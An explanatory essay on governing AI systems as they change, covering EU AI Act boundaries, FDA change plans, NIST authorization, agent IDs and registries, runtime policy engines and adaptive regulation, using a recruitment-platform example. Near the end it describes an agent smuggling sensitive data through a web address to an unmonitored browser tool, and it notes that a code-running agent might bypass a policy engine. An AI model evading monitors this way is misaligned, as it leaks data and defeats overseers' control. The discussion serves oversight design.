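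Even the broad boundary leaves out the recruiters. The Act defines an AI system as machine-based, so their habit of stopping at the fortieth file is neither a component nor a modification. The draft does consider how people use a tool when it explains why the tool is high-risk. In one example, background-check software flags some applicants, and employers may exclude them before anyone reviews their files, although human review is formally part of the process. December's platform closely fits this description. But the example explains why the software is high-risk from the start, and doesn't require anyone to notice that a team that used to read every file has stopped doing so.

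### Later dates

None of the high-risk duties apply to the platform yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, but left the core requirements as they were. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* reports that the amending law has been in force since 27 July 2026.

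One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows the official European standards is presumed to comply with the Act, but the bodies writing them missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a page its research service updated that month.

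The Act's high-risk rules apply to a system that was already in use before a cut-off date only if its design later changes significantly. The European Commission gives the cut-off as 2 August 2026, when the rules were originally due to start applying. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Private companies therefore benefit if their systems still count as old. An employer that has used a mediocre tool to screen job applicants since 2025 has a reason to leave it unchanged, or to describe every improvement as minor.

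### Three assumptions

Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act tacitly assumes that people can draw a meaningful boundary around a system at deployment, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that responsibility can follow clearly separate roles. They accept that these assumptions may hold for conventional AI but expect them to fail for agents that act and adapt by themselves.

The provisions largely bear out the first assumption. A provider has to classify its system before putting it on the market or into service, and the rule for combinations covers components that somebody configured to work together. If the employer connects its assistant to another company's calendar agent, the employer can assess the pair. But if the assistant finds a new agent for each task, nobody has configured the combination, which may last only two minutes. The Act does take some account of a system's surroundings.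 Article 15, for example, requires resilience against errors that arise from interaction with people or other systems, but a provider can build in resilience only against interactions it can roughly foresee.

The second assumption oversimplifies the law. Article 3(1) mentions adaptiveness, Article 9 makes risk management a continuous task, and Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout a system's life. The modification rules exist because the legislators expected systems to change. These rules work well when somebody knowingly makes a change, as the vendor did in March, but badly when a risk grows through behaviour outside the software or through many small steps, none of which prompts a new assessment. The objection is stronger in this narrower form. It also applies to conventional AI, since the screener isn't an agent and the recruiters are people.

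The Act also allows roles to change, under Article 25, but it assumes that somebody can identify the provider of a given system at any moment. Gardhouse and colleagues' best argument here is that the company that trains a model understands it best but can't foresee every tool that customers will connect to it, while the deployer knows the setting but can't examine the model. The amended Article 25(2) requires some information to be passed down this chain, with the gap for excluded uses described above. The Act also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components. Through that agreement, the video-analysis company should learn what its transcription service does, but the employer may not. When agents from three companies interact during a task, there may be no agreement at all, which brings back the problem of many hands.

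They conclude that rules built around separate models and systems will probably miss risks that arise only in use. This seems right for the recruitment platform, although much depends on guidelines that the Commission hasn't finished and on duties that don't yet apply.

### The case for fixed lines

The law often draws sharp lines through gradual changes. Most countries let people vote from their eighteenth birthday, even though maturity develops gradually, because judging each person's maturity would be slow, expensive and easy to abuse. A legal boundary of an AI system can likewise be useful without matching the technical one.

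Companies need to know their duties before they launch a product, and it would be unfair to fine them under a standard that an authority set afterwards. Fines for breaking the transparency rules alone can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Act also has to apply in the same way across the EU, and dozens of authorities will apply a list of uses more consistently than a general instruction to regulate according to risk. An applicant also benefits if one named provider has to answer an authority's questions, even when that provider caused only part of the harm. A more flexible rule would give each firm in the supply chain another chance to argue that its own contribution fell outside the system.

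Fixed boundaries encourage people to stay just short of them. A developer can keep its modification of a model to 30% of the original computing power, and a vendor can describe a ranking as "preparatory". Legislators can counter the second tactic with rules based on what a system does rather than how it is described, as the Commission tries to do for split systems. An inspector who reads the documents can at least see both tactics.

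The comparison with a birthday is weakest when a change has no clear date. A person turns eighteen on a known day, but the recruiters stopped reading files at some point between September and December. Legislators could still set a threshold, for instance by requiring a new assessment once recruiters read no more than a tenth of the rejected applications. This threshold would be as arbitrary as a voting age and perhaps as useful, but someone would have to keep counting how many rejected applications recruiters read.

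## Governance that follows a system as it changes

A count of unread applications is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Regulators, standards bodies and software companies have tried several ways to keep rules up to date as a system changes. These differ in what triggers a new review, who sees the change and who pays. We can apply them to three changes in the recruitment platform example: the vendor's new screening model in March, the assistant's email tool in June, and the recruiters' habit of skipping files in the autumn.

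### Change plans approved in advance

The EU AI Act exempts some planned changes from a new assessment, but a provider of recruitment software assesses its own plan. American medical-device law uses an outside reviewer. Since December 2022, a statute has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise a device together with a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan has three parts:

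- *Description of modifications:* what the manufacturer intends to change, and how well the changed device must perform.
- *Modification protocol:* how it will handle data, retrain, test and release each change, including the results a change has to reach.
- *Impact assessment:* the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The FDA's August 2025 version of the guidance keeps these parts. If a change is in the plan and the manufacturer follows the protocol, the manufacturer only has to document the change in its own quality records. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application before it is made. A manufacturer that departs from its plan risks having its device seized. The FDA also recommends that manufacturers use the label to tell users about the plan and any changes that affect how to use the device.

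Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, has gone through such an update, described in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. The new version had to meet the targets set for the original device on sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease it detects) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease it correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both training and testing. The developers also had to show that the new version was no worse than the previous one, within an agreed margin, for subgroups of patients.

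The fixed targets matter because small permitted losses can add up. If the margin is two percentage points, five updates could lower sensitivity for one subgroup by ten points without any single update exceeding the margin. The system could still meet its overall target if sensitivity improved for other patients. A plan therefore needs a fixed minimum for each subgroup as well as a comparison with the last version.

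*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans in only 28 of the 168 devices it counted for 2024, or 16.7%. Some manufacturers may not intend to change their devices, so the low share doesn't show that the plans are too expensive.

In the recruitment case, an approved plan would have suited the March change, because an outside reviewer could have set a minimum for applicants with career gaps before the vendor trained its new screener. But the autumn habit didn't change the product, so the vendor would have had nothing to report.

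### Declared boundaries and continuous monitoring

American federal agencies start from a declared boundary instead of a list of future changes. Under NIST's risk-management framework (SP 800-37), a senior official authorises an information system and accepts the remaining risk on the agency's behalf. The authorisation boundary marks what that decision covers, and it excludes connected systems that have their own authorisation. The agency then monitors the system and reviews the authorisation at set times or after certain events, such as a security breach or a significant change.

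The framework's 2010 edition also covered parts that come and go. An agency could add or remove such a part without reassessing the whole system, as long as the part stayed within limits already set in the security plan. This would work for an assistant that calls outside agents if the employer could say in advance what any such agent may receive and do. Those limits are much harder to set for an agent that interprets ordinary language than for a payment service with a fixed format.

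NIST has begun to adapt its methods to AI agents. It has been drafting separate sets of security controls for single agents and for groups of agents, and it started an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. Its work on identity covers how an organisation can recognise an agent and limit what it may do.

If the employer used this approach, it would bear the full cost, and the June email tool would trigger a review. The March change might go unreviewed because it happened in the vendor's software, unless a contract required the vendor to give notice. A good assessor might have discovered the autumn habit, since assessors can interview staff as well as test software.

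### Identifiers and registries for agents

A declared boundary doesn't help a bank when someone else's agent visits its website. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one user's chat session. The paper compares the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and can be used to look up its maintenance history. The ID would combine a unique string with information such as the system's documentation, past incidents, and links to any instances that this one created or was created by.

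They also suggest when a change should produce a new ID. A saved conversation keeps its ID when a user reopens it. If she asks for a second answer and continues from both, the two branches get separate IDs with a link to their common ancestor. A system assembled from several instances gets a new ID linked to its parts. The system identifier should change when a model is fine-tuned or when the model underneath a system is replaced. With such identifiers, the employer could have noticed in March that the vendor had replaced the screener.

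In one of Chan and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a user's agent starts several others, perhaps with different companies, and tells them to make scam calls. The telephone company records each calling agent's ID, and police can follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that police might also do this with internet addresses, so the IDs would save time but may not be necessary to solve the case.

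An ID is of little use if an attacker can alter it, forge one or attach somebody else's to their own agent. Encryption and digital signatures help prevent alteration and forgery, and a cryptographic link between an ID and an agent's outputs helps prevent the use of somebody else's ID. These measures don't ensure that the attached information is correct. By April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card, so even a genuine ID could have led to an outdated description. A user can also combine instances from two companies in their own software without either company knowing.

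Developers have since worked mostly on directories. *Beyond DNS* (2025) describes the NANDA Index, which links an agent's name to signed records of what the agent can do. *AgentHub* (2025) compares the index with a registry of tool servers and the Agent Name Service, which is modelled on the internet's domain-name system, and judges all three necessary but not sufficient. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID works inside one organisation. Agents that staff build with certain Microsoft tools appear automatically in the organisation's directory, according to *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025). In science, *AICID* (2026) presents an early prototype that gives an AI contributor a permanent number linked to its model version and human operator.

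These directories list agents, whereas Chan and colleagues wanted to label individual conversations. The directories differ in whether they name anyone responsible. *TessIndex* (2026) criticises the NANDA Index for not fully defining a record that links an agent to its owner. Without that link, a directory doesn't provide the thin identity that Arbel and colleagues want from AI-run companies.

### Rules for a whole sequence of actions

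A bank can use an identifier to find out whose agent it is dealing with, but not whether the agent's next action is acceptable. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* proposes checking each action before it happens, in light of everything the agent has already done. In its example, an agent preparing a report reads customer records, opens financial data, looks up competitors' prices and emails the result to someone outside the company. The agent has permission for every step, but the email may still be a breach because of what the agent read earlier.

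Suppose the company grades its data from 0 to 10 for sensitivity, with public prices at 1, customer records at 6 and unpublished accounts at 8. One of the paper's rules scores an external message by taking the grade of the most sensitive data the agent has touched and dividing it by the top grade. An email the agent sends after reading the unpublished accounts scores 0.8, but the same email would score 0.1 if the agent had read only public prices. An ordinary access permission can't make this distinction, because it records only whether the agent may read the database and whether it may send email.

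If one agent does all the work, its own history is enough. But if it gives a summary of the accounts to a second agent, which sends the email, the second agent's history shows only a hand-off and a message. The paper gives a similar example of a bank that must keep what its advisers know about pending deals from its traders. An advisory agent reads deal data and delegates a task to a trading agent. Each stays within its own permissions, so only a check that keeps a shared record of both can detect that deal information may have reached the trading agent.

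The general rule takes four inputs: the agent's identity, its steps so far, the step it proposes and the shared record. It returns a number *p* between 0 and 1, meant as the probability of a violation. A central "policy engine" combines the numbers from all its rules:

combined score = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Ten rules that each return 0.05 therefore together give 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40, so the engine might stop an action that no single rule would have stopped. The formula treats the rules as independent, but if all ten reacted to the same fact, the real probability could still be 5%. For now, the numbers measure seriousness more than probability, because nobody has enough labelled records of violations to calibrate them.

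Depending on the score, the engine allows the action, pauses it (perhaps for human approval) or blocks it. At the start of each task, it compares the agent's definition with a registered fingerprint. Adding the email tool in June would have changed the fingerprint and required a new registration. In the autumn, the engine could have blocked rejections of applicants whose files nobody had opened.

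The paper reports no experiments, and two of its three authors work at Kyvvu, which makes the engine the paper uses as an illustration. An agent that can write and run its own code might bypass the engine. The shared record covers only one organisation, so it couldn't follow a task from the employer's assistant to another company's agent.

### Regulation that expects to be wrong

Somebody has to revise the rules when they no longer fit the system. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that regulators should be able to act early and on a large scale, keep adjusting as they learn, and accept incomplete evidence when a risk could spread quickly. For example, a regulator might tighten a safety standard based on interim results from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

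Their main argument is about the cost of waiting. Early precautions tend to add costs at a steady rate, while harm in closely connected systems can multiply. Suppose a fault in a shared screening model affects ten employers and then reaches twice as many every month, at a loss of €1,000 for each employer. Extra tests would cost €20,000 a month:

| | Cost of the tests | Loss if there is a fault | Expected loss if the chance of a fault is 10% |
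|---|---|---|---|
| After 6 months | €120,000 | €640,000 | €64,000 |
| After 12 months | €240,000 | About €41 million | About €4.1 million |

Over six months, the tests cost more than the expected loss. Over a year, they cost far less than the loss they would prevent, provided that the loss keeps doubling and the tests work. Kolt and colleagues recognise that the case for acting early depends on how closely systems are connected. The case is therefore stronger for a model that thousands of employers share than for a habit in one recruitment team.

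They point out that existing frameworks allow for some revision but don't specify what evidence should lead to it. For instance, it is unclear what the EU would need to learn before adding a use to its high-risk list. They partly welcome this vagueness because detailed rules can't anticipate every case.

### What each response would have caught

The five responses put the work of noticing a change on different people:

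| Response | What triggers a new review | Who sees the change | Who pays | Changes on the platform it might have caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved change plan | A change outside the plan, or one that fails its tests | The manufacturer, and the regulator if there is a new application | Mostly the manufacturer | March, and June if the assistant had a plan |
| Authorization boundary | A set date or a significant event | The organisation's own assessors | The organisation | June, and perhaps the autumn |
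| Identifiers | Nothing automatic, though a service may refuse an agent | Companies that issue or receive the ID | Those companies | March |
| Run-time rules | Every proposed action, and any change to the agent's definition | The organisation that runs the engine | That organisation | June, and the autumn if the log includes opening files |
| Adaptive regulation | Evidence that a regulator thinks sufficient | The regulator, through tests and reports | Taxpayers and regulated companies | A pattern across many employers |

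Singapore has tried to combine several of these measures in its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026. The framework advises companies to limit an agent's tools, data and autonomy before using it, and to decide which actions need a person's approval. Companies should also test agents, introduce them gradually and monitor them afterwards, and should inform and train the people who use them.

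The framework also covers risks that come from people, such as automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much, especially one that has worked well before. An employer that followed this advice would have had reason to check in October whether approvers were still reading what they approved. But the framework is voluntary. The company decides what triggers a check, pays for it and sees the results itself, and no regulator has to be told that a safeguard has stopped working.

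### Do the two boundaries drift apart?

In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026) doubts that adding more safeguards can ever be enough. He distinguishes what a system can do from what its rules cover. Different teams usually set these two boundaries and change them at different times, so the system can do some things that no rule covers, and some rules cover things it can't do. He calls such rules "theater". He argues that both problems are unavoidable unless one mechanism defines both boundaries.

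From June, the assistant's software blocks any rejection message that a recruiter hasn't approved. But the check wouldn't cover a scheduling email in which the assistant tells an applicant they are unlikely to get the job. If the employer also searches the emails for salary figures, McCann would call the search theater, because the assistant has no access to salary data. That seems too harsh, since the search would become useful if somebody gave the assistant access by mistake.

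McCann relies mainly on Rice's theorem from 1953, which shows that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property that some programs have and others don't. "Never breaks the company's rules" is such a property. McCann concludes that if a system's programs can compute anything a computer can, nobody can govern its actions completely by analysing its behaviour.

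The theorem is sound, but it doesn't show that the two boundaries must diverge. It rules out any single checker that works for all programs, but engineers can still prove things about a particular program. Checking at run time is also easier, because it doesn't require predicting everything the program might do. To enforce "no email to outside addresses", software only has to check each address before sending. McCann's own proposal relies on such checks. Programs could only submit requests, not act directly, and a single gate would check each request and then carry it out or refuse it.

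He also calculates that monitoring 99% of the routes by which a system can act isn't enough. If each action has an independent 1% chance of using an unmonitored route, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

after *n* actions, which is 63% for 100 actions and 99.996% for 1,000. But agents tend to repeat themselves. An agent that uses only the monitored email tool never enters the gap, and one that always uses an unmonitored browser is in it from the start. An unmonitored action isn't necessarily harmful, either. If one in a thousand of them did harm, the chance of any harm in 1,000 actions would be about 1%. That may be tolerable for interview scheduling and not for a power grid.

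The single gate also can't prevent leaks without the right rules. In McCann's example, an agent hides sensitive data in a web address and passes it to its browsing tool, which no filter monitors. With his gate, the request to open the address would have to pass a check. If the gate checked only whether this agent may browse, it would let the data out. To stop the leak, it would need a rule about what the agent had read beforehand, as in the email case. McCann acknowledges that his design will enforce a bad policy, and that it covers only a system's actions, not the quality of what it writes.

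So the claim is good engineering advice, though the theorem doesn't prove it. If every action has to pass through one gate, a developer can't add an email tool and forget to connect it to the rules. McCann, who works at the software company Mashin, says that developers have to build this in from the start and that most existing agent frameworks would need a redesign. Even then, no gate in the software can define what recruiters are able to do, because they skipped files without sending any requests.

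### Cost, privacy, power and legal certainty

All of this checking costs money, though computing may be the smallest part. On McCann's own system, a governed action took a median of 0.23 milliseconds and an ungoverned one 0.24, a difference too small to matter. People's time is more expensive. If a company's agents propose 10,000 actions a day and the engine pauses 2% of them for approval, somebody has to make 200 decisions. At three minutes each, that is ten hours' work a day, and reviewers in a hurry will soon approve everything. A sensible employer would therefore check only a few actions that are hard to undo, such as rejections, and let agents make calendar entries without approval. Similarly, Chan and colleagues would introduce IDs first for large payments and contact with people, and would still let agents without an ID use services, perhaps at a slower rate.

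Privacy is harder to protect because the records have to contain some of the information they are supposed to guard. A log that shows which salary file an agent opened may also show the salaries. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* suggests splitting the log so that auditors can see which rule applied and the engine's decision, while only people investigating an incident can see the content. Companies could also use identifiers to track a person's assistant across websites, much as they use cookies. Using a new ID for each conversation makes this tracking harder, but it also makes it harder to learn that the same agent caused trouble last week. The employer could reasonably keep long histories for agents that move money and short ones for agents that book rooms.

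Whoever runs a registry or a policy engine gains power over those who depend on it. A registry could exclude a competitor's agents, and a government could force companies to reveal who is behind an ID. *Beyond DNS* describes the NANDA Index as a "quilt" in which companies can keep their own registries, and agents can have either centrally certified or decentralised identifiers. That spreads control over the listings, but it won't help much if every large bank accepts certificates from only two companies. A public rule requiring services to accept any certificate that meets an open standard would address that problem more directly. People who run their own agents would also need a cheap way to get an ID, and Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a service that automated security certificates for websites, as a possible model.

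Companies may also object that they can't plan if the rules keep changing. Change plans mostly avoid this problem because a manufacturer knows before launch which later changes it can make without further approval. It is a bigger problem with adaptive regulation, where a company could spend a year meeting one standard and then find that interim test results had led to a different one. Legislators could limit the damage by fixing in advance who may change a rule, on what kind of evidence and with how much notice, and by letting an emergency rule expire unless somebody confirms it. Detailed rules with fixed dates don't guarantee certainty either. The EU's postponement of its high-risk duties took effect only six days before the first of them were due to apply.
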